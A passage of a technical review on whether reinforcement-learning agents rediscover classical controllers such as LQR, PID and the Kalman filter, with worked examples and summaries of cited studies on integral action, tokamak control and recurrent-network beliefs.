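Each of the three conditions matters. If one variable always starts at zero and nothing disturbs it, the runs contain no information about the gains on that variable, and Σ is not invertible. Random disturbances to the plant would fix this. The start must be stabilising and the steps small because the cost goes to infinity at the edge of the stable region. In the example, the slope of the cost at k = 0.1 is −49, and a gradient step with step size 0.05 moves k to 2.57, where the state grows by 57% per time step.

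The natural policy gradient, a variant, multiplies the gradient by Σ⁻¹, which shrinks the step when the state decays slowly. With the same step size, k then goes from 0.1 to 0.57. Fazel and colleagues prove a considerably faster convergence rate for this variant. They also prove convergence for an agent without a model that must estimate the gradient from simulated runs. The number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with the relevant properties of the problem.

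The theorem covers policies that are gain matrices. If the policy is a neural network, LQR is still the best policy for the same plant and cost, but the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent on the network's weights will find it.

### PID

PID does not use the full state, so it generally cannot reproduce the LQR gain. The question is whether learning finds the best three PID gains. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues prove that it does for a deliberately simple objective. They draw states z from a fixed distribution, let the controller act once, and charge a quadratic cost for the next state and the action. The state z includes the running integral, and the plant moves to a(z) + b·u plus noise. Completing the square gives

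expected cost = constant + M × (average of (u − u*)²)

where u* is the best single action in state z and M is a positive constant. Since the PID action is linear in its gains, minimising this cost is an ordinary least-squares regression of u* on the three PID features. Its error surface is a bowl with one lowest point, and gradient descent reaches that point from any starting gains.

In the quadratic example plant from the previous section, the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and M is 2.2. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes 44% of the remaining error in every gain, so about 0.3% of the initial error is left after ten steps. Training ends at the one-step gains of 0.5, 0.045 and 0.545.

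The proof relies on several assumptions, and common situations violate most of them:

- The action enters the plant affinely, through the constant b. This excludes a motor that saturates or a valve whose flow is a curved function of the command.
- The distribution of states does not depend on the policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning it does, because the policy determines which states the plant visits.
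- The learner knows b, the effect of its action on the next state, so the method is not model-free. The alternative is to try different actions from the same starting state with the same noise, which a simulator allows but a real machine usually does not.
- The three PID features vary independently enough for a regression to separate them (full-rank excitation). Data from a well-controlled loop often fail this condition.
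- The noise averages zero, and its contribution to the cost does not depend on the action.

The objective also covers only the next step, so the best one-step gains may not stabilize the loop. In the example, they stabilize it near the target, but large errors grow without limit.

The integral gain of 0.045 is nonzero only because the cost penalizes the running integral. If the cost counted just the next error and the action, the gains would be 0.5, 0 and 0.5, since the next error doesn't depend on the integral. Even without that penalty, an integral term can help over long horizons by cancelling a constant push on the plant. So theory predicts integral action only when the cost or the disturbances make it useful.

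Convergence can also be slow, depending on which parameters the learner adjusts. The recurrent network that is exactly equivalent to PID stores the derivative gain divided by the sampling period. With uncorrelated features and a sampling period of 0.02, the curvature of the cost with respect to the network's weights is about 10,000 times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. Gradient descent on the weights is therefore slow along the flattest direction, but gradient descent on the gains themselves avoids this problem.

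In *Globally Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning with PID Control Policies*, Sharma, Suttle and Sivaranjani (2025) address the long-horizon problem for linear plants. They add the running sum of the output to the state, which turns PID into state feedback with restricted gains. One algorithm first identifies the plant and then tunes all three gains. The other is model-free but tunes only the proportional and integral gains, because the gradient for the derivative gain requires a plant model. They conclude that both algorithms reach the best gains, exactly or approximately, because the cost has the gradient-domination property in the PID gains.

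The proof seems to work only for plants with at most two state variables. It applies the chain rule as if the PID gains could be recovered from any set of state gains. But a plant with n state variables has n + 1 state gains, counting the one on the running sum, so three PID gains cannot produce every combination of them when n is greater than 2. In that case, the gradient with respect to the PID gains can be zero even when the gradient with respect to the state gains is not.

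The same reasoning would also cover proportional control on its own, for which this third-order plant is a counterexample:

y(t) = 2.4y(t−1) − 1.92y(t−2) + 0.512y(t−3) + 2.4u(t−1) + 0.512u(t−3)

With u = −ky, the output dies away at k = 0 and k = 2 but grows at k = 1, where most terms cancel and leave y(t) = −1.92y(t−2). The cost therefore has separate low points near 0 and 2, and small gradient steps cannot cross from one to the other. If the cost penalises control effort heavily, the low point near 2 is clearly worse. Zheng and colleagues point out that the set of stabilising gains can be highly disconnected when a controller without memory acts on only part of the state. Integral and derivative terms may connect such regions on some plants, but there is no general guarantee.

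In simulations of an 8-variable chemical reactor and a 48-variable benchmark, Sharma and colleagues' algorithms nonetheless quickly learned to follow the target. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement-learning method, needed far more samples to start stabilising the plants and tracked the target much less accurately, even though its policy also set PID gains. On the reactor, PI control removed the steady-state error, but an LQR policy learned by gradient descent did not.

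### LQG and the Kalman filter

Under partial observability, the agent has to learn a memory as well as a gain. Zheng and colleagues analyse the LQG cost as a function of all the weights of a linear controller with memory ξ. They prove that the stabilising controllers form at most two separate regions, and that it makes no difference which region the agent searches.

A controller with one memory variable, ξ, shows why. To stabilise an unstable plant, the reading must affect ξ and ξ must affect the action, so neither of these two weights can pass through zero. Changing the sign of both leaves the controller's behaviour the same, so the two regions are mirror images and contain equally good optima. If the plant is stable without control, both weights can be zero and there is only one region.

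A more serious difficulty is that the gradient can vanish at bad controllers. Consider the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) with process and sensor noise of variance 1. The controller may use readings only up to the previous step:

ξ(t) = p·y(t−1), u(t) = q·ξ(t)

If p = q = 0, the controller does nothing, and the average cost is 5.26 per step, compared with 2.55 for the LQG controller under the same restriction on readings. Yet the gradient is zero at the do-nothing controller, because the action depends only on the product pq, and changing one weight while the other is zero has no effect. Changing both can lower the cost, to 4.86 at p = 0.1 and q = −0.1, or raise it, to 5.76 at p = q = 0.1, so the do-nothing controller is a saddle point. This also shows that LQG lacks the gradient domination that made LQR easy. A network with very small initial weights starts close to such a point, and training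 may take a while to leave it.

Zheng and colleagues prove that every suboptimal resting point has some form of this defect, in which part of the memory either receives no information or has no effect on the action. So if gradient descent settles at a controller that uses its whole memory, that controller is globally optimal and is the LQG controller up to a change of coordinates. This is a useful check after training, but it doesn't guarantee that training will settle at such a controller. They also construct an example in which the cost near the optimum is extremely steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows the final approach.

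The check assumes that the controller has as many memory variables as the plant has state variables. Recurrent networks usually have many more, so some are redundant even in the optimal controller, and redundancy no longer distinguishes bad resting points from good ones.

*Globally Convergent Policy Search over Dynamic Filters for Output Estimation* (2022) gives conditions under which gradient descent finds the optimal filter. The key requirement is that the filter be "informative", meaning that the matrix of correlations between the filter's memory and the plant's true state has full rank. A filter that ignores its readings is not informative. If the filter stays informative by a fixed margin, every point where the gradient is zero is optimal. The paper therefore adds a penalty that grows as the filter loses information about the state, and proves that gradient descent on the new objective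 approaches an optimal filter with an error proportional to 1/T after T steps. Gradient descent converges faster on LQR, where the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2023), in *Learning the Kalman Filter with Fine-Grained Sample Complexity*, note that the earlier method needs a known model, a plant that is stable without control, and a starting filter that is already informative. Their method avoids all three requirements by learning the filter one step at a time. It learns the weights for the first step, freezes them, learns the weights for the second step, and so on. Each one-step problem is quadratic in the new weights, so descent can start from zero and can converge to only one point.

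On the random walk from the first section, with an initial variance of 2, the best weights on the reading follow the same sequence of Kalman gains and reach 0.618 by the fourth problem. In general, the solutions approach the steady filter exponentially fast, so the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. The number of samples grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

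However, Zhang and colleagues train the filter on its estimation error. The learner sees only a score for each estimate, but computing that score requires a simulator that knows the true state. A reinforcement-learning agent normally receives a reward for controlling the plant, and that reward does not directly measure how well the agent's memory estimates the state. By the separation principle, one could learn the filter this way and then learn the LQR gain. But that procedure already separates the controller into the classical design's two parts, so its success would not show that an agent trained only on the control reward discovers them.

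### Q-learning compared with identifying the plant

Policy gradients are not the only route to the LQR gain. Q-learning estimates Q(x, u), the total cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards, and then chooses the action with the lowest value. For the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), this function is

Q(x, u) = x² + u² + 1.618(x + u)²

and the lowest value is at u = −0.618x. An agent that learns the coefficients of Q from data has therefore learned the LQR gain, even if it never estimates the plant.

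In *Comparative Study of Q-Learning for State-Feedback LQG Control with an Unknown Model*, Liu, Marelli and colleagues (2025) test whether learning a controller without first modelling the plant has any advantage. In their setting, random disturbances act on the plant but the controller measures the state exactly, so there is no Kalman filter to learn. They prove that their Q-learning algorithm converges to the optimal controller if the data remain varied enough. The classical alternative estimates the plant's matrices by maximum likelihood and solves the Riccati equation with the estimates. They prove that, with enough data, the classical method's errors are as small as any unbiased method could achieve.

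The simulations agreed with the theory. On a plant with two state variables and one input, averaged over 1,000 runs, the classical method was more accurate and used 130.3 multiplications per sample, compared with 200.7 for Q-learning. When the researchers replaced the random inputs with each method's own controller after 200 steps, Q-learning improved much more slowly, while the classical method was hardly affected. The likely cause is the closed-loop problem that also affects PID regression, in which feedback makes the actions almost a fixed multiple of the state. The comparison covers only one Q-learning algorithm on linear plants, but in that setting learning arrives at the classical controller, with more computation than the classical method needs.

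Liu and colleagues also discount later costs, as most reinforcement-learning methods do, and this changes the optimal gain. For the plant above, the textbook LQR gain is 0.618, but the optimal gain falls to 0.615 if each step reduces the weight of future costs by 1%, and to 0.588 if it reduces the weight by 10%. A trained gain of 0.59 could therefore be right for the agent's objective.

### Nonlinear plants

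For nonlinear plants, the prediction applies only near a particular trajectory. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Parunandi and colleagues, 2020) expands the optimal policy around a nominal trajectory, the path the plant would follow without noise. The expansion is a planned action, plus a gain times the deviation from that path, plus higher-order terms. The gain comes from a backward recursion like the Riccati recursion, but with extra terms that multiply the slope of the remaining cost by the curvature of the plant's dynamics.

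At an equilibrium where the running cost is zero, the cost-to-go is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. The extra terms then vanish, leaving the LQR gain for the linearised plant. Along a moving trajectory the slope is generally not zero, so applying LQR to the linearised plant would give a different gain.

The plant x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2x(t)² + u(t), with a cost of x² + u² per step, shows how far the local prediction reaches. Solving Bellman's equation as a power series gives

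u = −0.618x − 0.145x² + smaller terms

The first coefficient is the LQR gain from the linear example. The quadratic term changes the action by about 2% at x = 0.1 and by about 12% at x = 0.5. An optimal agent's policy should therefore have a slope of −0.618 at the target and measurable curvature around it.

The prediction depends on the reward as well as the plant, because it requires a cost that is smooth and roughly quadratic near the target. Many rewards in reinforcement learning do not meet this condition. If an agent earns one point for every step on which the error is below some tolerance, errors within the tolerance are not penalised, and there is no LQR problem to compare the task with. Small amounts of noise matter less. Wang and colleagues show that when a policy optimised for the noise-free plant is used on the noisy one, its cost exceeds the optimum by an amount proportional to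 the fourth power of the noise level.

Showing that training finds even this local optimum requires a separate proof. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the global guarantee to problems close to LQR. For a broader class of nonlinear plants, Nguyen and Cui (2026), in *Parallel Policy-Gradient Method for Parameter Optimization of Nonlinear Feedback Controllers*, derive a policy gradient that reduces to Fazel and colleagues' formula when the plant is linear and the cost quadratic. The argument that the gradient vanishes only at the optimum does not carry over to these plants, because it depends on the linear structure. Nguyen and Cui also restrict the search to parameters for which the controller stabilises the plant from every starting state.

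Far from equilibrium, the optimal policy may not resemble a linear controller. A pendulum hanging straight down can reach the top by swinging left or right first, so the best action can jump from one direction to the other between neighbouring states. A linear controller multiplies the state by a matrix of gains, so it cannot reproduce such a jump.

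## Do trained agents learn proportional, integral and derivative action?

The state of a pendulum or a drone consists mostly of positions and velocities, so its LQR gain is a set of proportional and derivative gains. Trained agents learn proportional and derivative action fairly easily, partly because designers usually give them the velocities. Integral action is harder to learn because it needs memory, which most policies lack. The clearest successes come from policies whose designers added that memory by hand.

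### Proportional and derivative action

In CartPole, a standard simulated task, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. *Learn to Exceed* (2020) calculates the LQR gains as −0.93 on the cart's position, −2.02 on its velocity, 32.3 on the pole's angle and 11.0 on its angular velocity. The ratio of the last two gains means that this controller reacts to the angle the pole would reach in about 0.34 seconds. The paper used the LQR controller as a demonstrator for a neural network and compared the two by how long they kept the pole up. Because small changes in the gains barely affect performance near the optimum, similar scores are weak evidence that the gains matched.

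Any linear controller that holds a pendulum upright needs both a proportional and a derivative term. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) uses a pendulum of mass 1 and length 1, with gravity set to 10. The controller u = −k₁ × (angle) − k₂ × (angular velocity) can stabilise it only if k₁ is above 10, so that the control outweighs gravity, and k₂ is positive, so that oscillations die away. If we already know that an agent balances this pendulum, we therefore learn almost nothing more by finding a PD law in it.

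The sizes of the gains can also depend on where training began. The same paper varied mass and length by up to 25% and searched for the two gains that worked best on average over 50 sampled pendulums. The heaviest and longest pendulum needs k₁ above 15.6 to be stable, and one search started barely inside the stable region, at k₁ = 16 and k₂ = 40. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a controller and improving it, first moved the gains away from the edge of that region rather than straight towards the optimum. If training had stopped early, the gains would have reflected the need for stability more than the cost function.

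The most direct measurement for neural networks comes from the fixed-wing drone described earlier. All four of the policy's proportional and derivative slopes had the same signs as the PID autopilot's, but its ratio of derivative to proportional gain was 2.3 times the autopilot's in pitch and 0.43 times the autopilot's in roll. So the agent had learned PD control, but not the autopilot's tuning. The policy was not compared with the LQR gains for its own reward.

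Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with two hidden layers in simulation and used it to balance a real pendulum on a cart. The units pass positive signals and block negative ones, so the policy is piecewise affine. It divides the states into regions, and in each region the motor voltage is a fixed set of gains times the state, plus a constant.

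When the researchers tapped the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees, the trained policy restored it much faster after counterclockwise taps than after clockwise ones. They conclude that the network had not learned the plant's symmetry. A linear controller would respond to mirror-image disturbances with mirror-image actions, so this is evidence against a single set of PD gains over that range. They did not compare the policy with LQR, and such a comparison would mean little because their reward only required the cart to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright.

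Their two controllers also show that the PD form is not enough for reliable balancing. Both had the same inputs and architecture, but the first was trained on a simplified linear model without friction and the second on a detailed model. On the real apparatus, the first either lost control of the pendulum or shook constantly, while the second balanced it and withstood the taps. In simulations of the detailed model from 80,979 starting states, the first succeeded in 20% of cases and the second in 57%.

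The agents in these studies received rates of change as inputs, so they did not have to work them out from positions. Xu and Tran gave their network both velocities, and the fixed-wing drone's policy received its angular rates. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), a comparison of learned and classical controllers for quadrotors (drones with four rotors), gives its policy the errors in velocity and angular velocity as well as those in position and orientation. To learn derivative action, such an agent only has to learn a weight for each rate. An agent that sees only positions also has to estimate the rates by storing at least one earlier reading and subtracting it from the current one, without amplifying sensor noise too much.

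### Why integral action needs memory

Integral action requires a policy to use more than the present reading. In the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + d, where d is a constant push of unknown size, holding x at zero takes an action of −d. But the reading at zero is the same whatever d is, so a policy that depends only on the present reading produces the same action there for every push and can cancel only one value of d.

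A controller that cancels every push must therefore store a number that can take any value and stays constant while the error is zero. Suppose that the memory is linear, with

m(t+1) = a·m(t) + b·e(t)

If the memory m has to keep a nonzero value while e is zero, a must be exactly 1. Then m is b times the running sum of the error.

Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, showed that if a controller for a linear plant cancels a class of disturbances exactly, and continues to do so when the plant changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, informally describes this copy as a model of the controller's outside world. An integrator with zero input produces a constant, so cancelling constant disturbances in this way requires an integrator. Cancelling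 a sine wave requires an oscillator of the same frequency.

Both conditions matter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot that needs a constant drive force to keep its speed while climbing a slope. A robot that can measure the slope and has an accurate model of its weight and motors could calculate the force without an integrator. The principle applies when the load is unknown or the model is slightly wrong, as is nearly always true of real machines.

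The integrator can also take the form of an estimate of the load. *Profile-Anchored Control* (2026) shows for a second-order plant that its integral action is equivalent to a disturbance observer, which estimates the push from the gap between predicted and actual motion and then subtracts it. The equivalence is easy to check on the one-variable plant. Let the controller keep an estimate D of the push, apply u = −0.4x − D, and predict that the next state will be 0.9x + u + D. After each step it adds 20% of the prediction error to D. Starting from x = 0 and D = 0, the action works out as

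u(t) = −0.5x(t) − 0.1 × (sum of x up to now)

This is a PI controller with gains of 0.5 and 0.1. A network may therefore have learned integral action even if the most obvious variable in its memory is an estimate of wind or friction.

### A network that sees only the error

Most deep reinforcement-learning policies for control have been feed-forward networks, whose action depends only on the current inputs. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Local Stability and Convergence Analysis of Neural Network Controllers*, prove that if the error is the only input, such a network keeps a steady-state error for every constant target except one. Their plant is x′ = Ax + Bu, where x′ is the rate of change of the state. With a constant target r and a network R, the action is R(e) and the error changes at the rate

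e′ = A(e − r) − B·R(e)

At e = 0 the right-hand side is −A·r − B·R(0). Because R(0) is a fixed output of the network, this is zero for only one target, r = −A⁻¹B·R(0). At any other target, zero error is not a resting point, so if the loop settles, it settles with a nonzero error.

With A = −1 and B = 1, holding x at r requires an action of r. If the network is R(e) = 5·tanh(e) and the target is 2, x settles at 1.66. Adding a constant of 0.424 inside the tanh removes the offset at this target, but x then settles at 0.35 when the target is 0. An agent trained and tested on one target may therefore show no offset simply because it has learned the right constant. Changing the target or the load would reveal this.

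The theorem uses the inverse of A, so it excludes plants that can rest at any target without control, such as a frictionless cart. A constant push would still displace such a cart under a memoryless policy. The theorem also assumes that the network's only input is the error. A policy that receives the target as a separate input can learn the right action for each target, though not for each unknown load.

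Fu and colleagues also prove that giving the network the integral of the error, s, as a second input is enough to remove the offset, again provided that the loop has a resting point and settles there. Their reasoning is the same as for PID, and they provide a local stability test for whether the loop settles.

Near its resting point, the extended network behaves like a PI controller. The gains of the example network, 5·tanh(w·e + v·s) with weights w and v, depend on the target because tanh flattens as the required action grows. They are 84% of their full values at a target of 2 and 36% at a target of 4. In simulations, neural controllers and linear PI controllers with matching linearised dynamics responded almost identically to small disturbances. So if the designer supplies the integral as an input, the resemblance to PI comes mostly from that input.

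### Offsets that integral action would not explain

Trained policies often leave offsets even without an unknown load. In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) trained an agent to keep a simulated car at a set distance behind another car moving at constant speed. The agent received the gap error, the relative speed and its own acceleration. The correct action at the target is zero, so the task does not require an integrator. The agent was trained with DDPG, an actor-critic method, on a quadratic penalty. It settled 0.27 metres from the target, whereas a numerically optimised controller left an error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

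The likely reason is that a quadratic penalty gives small errors very little weight. With the paper's weights, an error of 0.27 metres adds about 0.0001 to the penalty per step, and the agent's total penalty for the episode was 9.24, compared with 9.12 for the optimised controller. Penalising the absolute error instead makes the penalty for the same error about 55 times as large, and it reduced the offset to 3 millimetres. Adding a penalty on accumulated error to the quadratic one reduced the offset to between 7 and 9 millimetres. This added penalty changes only the training signal and does not give the policy integral action. The policy still has no memory of past error, so it could not adapt to an unknown headwind.

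The reward can even make an offset optimal. In the one-variable example with a push of 1, suppose the penalty at each step is x² + u². Holding x at exactly zero requires u = −1 forever, which gives a penalty of 1 per step. Letting x rest at 0.099 gives a slightly lower penalty, and if the weight on u² is raised to 10, the best resting point is 0.91. Designers who want zero offset can penalise changes in the action instead of its size, because holding a constant action then incurs no penalty.

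If training contains no persistent disturbances, a reward-maximising agent gains no reward from learning integral action. Even a perfect copy of LQR would lack it. *Handling Control System Optimality* (Li, 2026) optimises over all possible control inputs, not just feedback laws, and still obtains a fixed gain on the present state.

These causes are hard to separate on real machines. The *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024) describes ten agents trained on a laboratory pendulum. All ten learned to swing it up and nine could balance it indefinitely, but the cart did not always come to its target position. Friction, the reward and incomplete training could each explain this.

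### Policies with an added integrator

Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, added an integrator to the policy's output, a method they call integral action state augmentation. The network outputs two numbers for each actuator. The first is an ordinary action, and the second is added to a running sum. The applied action is the first number plus the scaled sum. If this total exceeds the actuator's limit, a correction shrinks the sum. Without this correction, the sum would keep growing while the actuator was saturated and would take a long time to come back down, a problem engineers call windup.

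They tested the method in simulation on an inverter, which had to hold the voltage of a small power grid while the load varied, and on an electric motor, which had to follow changing current targets. For each system they trained 550 agents with standard DDPG and 550 with the integrating output, each from different random starting weights, then compared the best agent of each kind with a PI controller. The table gives the average square root of the error, as a fraction of the voltage or current limit, so lower is better.

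| Test | Standard agent | Agent with integrating output | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid voltage, steady loads | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Grid voltage, varying load | 0.0572 | 0.0322 | 0.0332 |
| Motor current, settled | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |
| Motor current, changing targets | 0.1443 | 0.0745 | 0.0371 |

In the steady-state tests, the integrating output reduced this measure by 48% for the grid and 62% for the motor. The paper reports 52% and 38%, which are the fractions that remained. Because of the square root, the errors themselves fell by more. If all the motor errors within a test were equal, they would have fallen from about 1.5% to 0.2% of the current limit.

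On the grid, the new agent matched the PI controller, and the error that both still had was probably sensor noise. On the motor, the PI controller was far more accurate. Weber and colleagues point out that they had tuned the training settings for the grid only. Another explanation is that the running sum, though an exact integrator, adds up the network's second output rather than the error. The agent therefore still has to learn to make that output zero only when the error is zero. If the network outputs zero at an error of 0.2%, the loop settles there and the error remains.

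The method also made training results vary more between agents, and the median motor agent performed slightly worse with the integrating output than without it. The improvements in the table therefore apply to the best of several hundred agents, not to a typical one.

### Plasma current in a tokamak

A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy read 92 sensors and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coil circuits 10,000 times per second. It controlled a wide range of plasma shapes but left the plasma current significantly offset from its target. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) later attributed this offset to the policy's feed-forward network, which cannot compute the integral of the error from only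 the latest sensor readings. They considered a recurrent network but judged it more likely to overfit to the simulator.

Instead, they calculated the average error in the current since the start of the episode and gave it to the network as an extra input. They tested this in a simulated one-second run with constant targets, using three random starting points with the new input and three without. The input considerably reduced the offset in the current, while errors in the plasma's shape were slightly higher but comparable. Their experiments on the real tokamak tested other improvements, so the evidence for this one comes from simulation.

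An average is not strictly an integral. If the error settles at some value, its average approaches the same value, so in the long run the average acts like extra proportional gain and leaves a small offset. But the average changes slowly once the episode is under way, so the policy can give it much more weight than the present error without destabilising the loop. Over 10,000 steps this is probably close enough to integral action, and the average stays within a range that suits a neural network.

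The same paper shows why a stricter reward can't replace integral action. On the shape-holding task, a stricter reward cut the average shape error in simulation from 0.35 to 0.18 centimetres. On the real tokamak, however, the agent trained with the stricter reward had a larger error than the other agent, 0.86 centimetres against 0.70. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the training range. Changing the reward can reduce only errors that occur in the simulator, whereas integral action also corrects persistent errors that the simulator leaves out.

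The fixed-wing drone shows that supplying an integral may not be enough to remove a steady error. Its policy received integrated errors that decayed by 1% per step to keep them bounded, so under a constant error of 1 degree the integral stopped growing at 100. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* describes a reward that also treated all errors below 3 degrees as equally good. Removing a small offset therefore earned little extra reward, and the offset remained in flight.

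That policy could in principle have learned integral action itself, because its inputs also included its previous action. Adding a multiple of the current error to the previous action at every step is integral control in its incremental form. But the previous action must have a weight of exactly 1, and nothing in the reward favoured 1 over 0.95.

### Recurrent networks and the bound on LSTMs

A recurrent network has its own memory, so it might learn integral action without help. As noted earlier, though, an LSTM's output is bounded, so it cannot perform exact integral action indefinitely. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues give the bound as the sum of the absolute values of the readout's weights and constant term. Under a constant error of 1, the action of a PID controller with Kp = 0.4, Ki = 0.1 and Δ = 1 passes 10 after 96 steps, so an LSTM whose output cannot exceed 10 cannot match it after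 that.

This has little bearing on real control loops, where actuators saturate too and engineers limit the integral to prevent windup. A constant error also means that the controller is already failing. In a working loop, the integral settles. Against a push of 1, it has to supply and hold an action of −1, which is well within an LSTM's range.

The more relevant difficulty is holding a value. An LSTM multiplies its stored value at each step by a learned factor between 0 and 1, so its memory tends to leak. A small leak has little effect. In the earlier example, reducing the leak from 1% per step to 0.1% cuts the offset from 0.095 to about 0.01. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues note that an LSTM can learn the integral over the horizons on which it trains. Its behavior over longer horizons is uncertain, since training on 500-step episodes does little to favor a memory that lasts 50,000 steps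 over one that lasts 5,000.

So an LSTM could learn a good approximation of integral action. However, there seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 showing that a recurrent policy trained on reward alone learned it unaided. This is weak evidence that such policies fail to learn it, because the groups most concerned with offsets avoided recurrent networks. Weber and colleagues considered these networks hardly compatible with the leading training algorithms, and Tracey and colleagues were worried about the simulator.

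Recent work on drones in wind mostly supplies the disturbance estimate separately. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) reports that a small quadrotor in strong, steady wind reached zero steady-state position error, while two hand-tuned controllers kept a residual error. But the designers had built in an observer that estimates the wind as a constant, and learning tuned the observer's gains together with the controller. *WAND* (2026) uses a separate network to estimate the wind for its navigation policy. One estimator it evaluates, an LSTM, had a typical error of 0.12 m/s² in constant wind and 0.25 m/s² in mixed wind, so recurrent networks can evidently estimate such a disturbance when trained to do so. Even with this kind of estimate, the navigation policy clearly outperformed simple compensation only when the designers both added a wind-specific reward and let the estimate's influence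 grow from zero during training.

*Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) comes closest to showing an agent learn integral action unaided. Errors in a drone's assumed mass or battery voltage act like a constant vertical push, so the researchers varied the strength of gravity between training runs. This forced the policy to correct its thrust using velocity feedback. The variation encourages integral action, but a high proportional gain on the velocity error would also correct much of the disturbance, leaving a small offset.

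To test directly for integral action, researchers could train a recurrent policy that receives only the error, with a new constant load in each episode and no penalty on the size of the action. They could then apply loads across and slightly beyond the training range and run each trial for ten times the training horizon. High proportional gain would leave an offset from the start, and this offset would grow with the load. A leaky integral would leave a much smaller offset. A memory that worked only over the training horizon would begin to drift later in the trial.

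## Do agents with memory learn something like a Kalman filter?

Agents with recurrent memory learn to store information about parts of the plant that they cannot measure, and researchers have read it out of several of them. There is much less evidence that the agents give noisier readings less weight, as a Kalman filter does. In the most direct test, some reinforcement-learning agents did this and others relied more on the worse source of information, depending on their architecture.

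### Why the belief is enough

A recurrent network has a fixed number of memory units, so it has to compress its history of readings and actions. The belief, which is the probability of each possible present state given that history, is a sufficient summary. For each action, it determines the expected reward and the distribution of the next reading, and the next belief follows from the present belief, the action and the new reading. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give each action the same expected reward now and the same probabilities of later beliefs, so the same action is best for both.

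In the random walk from the first section, for example, an old estimate of 0 and a new reading of 2 give a new estimate of 1.236, as do an old estimate of 2 and a new reading of 0.764. An optimal controller doesn't need to remember which of these happened.

This argument proves that the belief is enough, but an agent may need less. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) used temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to train recurrent networks to predict future reward. The networks took no actions. In tasks borrowed from mouse experiments, an odour preceded a reward by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version, 10% of trials had no reward, so the network's predictions during the wait had to account for the chance that none was coming.

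The belief in this model is a list of 25 probabilities. A linear readout from networks with 50 units recovered 61% of the variance of the beliefs in one task and 67% in the other, compared with 38% and 41% before training. Networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, but their memory resembled the belief much less. Accurate prediction therefore did not require a memory that closely resembled the belief, although larger networks tended towards one.

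Hennig and colleagues could decode beliefs even from networks whose memory they had never trained, if the random starting weights were suitable. The time the memory took to return to its resting state distinguished trained from untrained networks better than decoding did. A belief should take longer to return to rest after an odour than after a reward, because the longest wait for a reward was 14 time steps and the shortest gap before the next odour was 10. Every trained network with 50 units showed this difference, and the untrained ones did not.

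### What Q-learning agents keep and discard

Agents that act show a similar pattern. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) trains five types of recurrent network by Q-learning on two kinds of task. In the T-Maze, the agent finds out at the start which side the treasure is on, walks down a corridor of length 50 or 100, and then has to turn to that side. In one version, it sometimes moves in a random direction. In Mountain Hike, the agent has to reach a summit using only noisy readings of its altitude, and in the harder version it doesn't know which way it is facing.

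They compared memory and belief by mutual information, the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. It is zero if the two are independent, and it does not depend on the coordinates in which the network stores the belief, so it also includes nonlinear codes that a linear probe would miss. They calculated the beliefs exactly in the T-Maze and approximated them with a set of sampled states in Mountain Hike. They then used a separate neural network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information.

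The mutual information rose during training in every task. The shorter T-Maze has 102 states in which the agent can still act. An optimal agent visits them equally often, so identifying the state exactly takes log₂(102) = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. Choosing a side takes only one bit, but a Q-learning network also has to predict the discounted reward, which depends on how far the agent still has to walk. An agent trained by policy gradients might therefore keep less information.

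Agents whose memory had more mutual information with the belief also tended to get more reward, with linear correlations between 0.53 and 0.82. But both quantities rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Mutual information also can't distinguish a filter from a store of raw data. A network that memorised every reading would have the maximum mutual information, because the belief is a function of the readings.

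In their most informative experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that had no effect on the reward. Each variable followed a random walk with process noise of variance 1, and the agent received readings of it with sensor noise of variance 1. This is the worked example from the first section, so a Kalman filter whose gain settles at 0.618 computes the exact belief about each variable. During training, the agent's memory lost information about these beliefs and gained information about the beliefs that mattered for reward. Both changes continued long after the policy had become optimal. So even where the Kalman filter was the right estimator, the agents did not keep its estimate unless it helped them earn reward.

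### Memory as the gradient of the value function

If memory keeps only what is useful for acting, it should be possible to say more precisely what that is. As mentioned earlier, Leeftink and colleagues propose the gradient of the value function, which measures how much the cost still to come would change if the state changed slightly. Their account starts from Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classical condition for optimal control. Suppose that the action enters the plant linearly through a matrix B and that effort costs ½uᵀRu. If λ is the value gradient, the best action minimises

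½uᵀRu + uᵀBᵀλ, which gives u = −R⁻¹Bᵀλ

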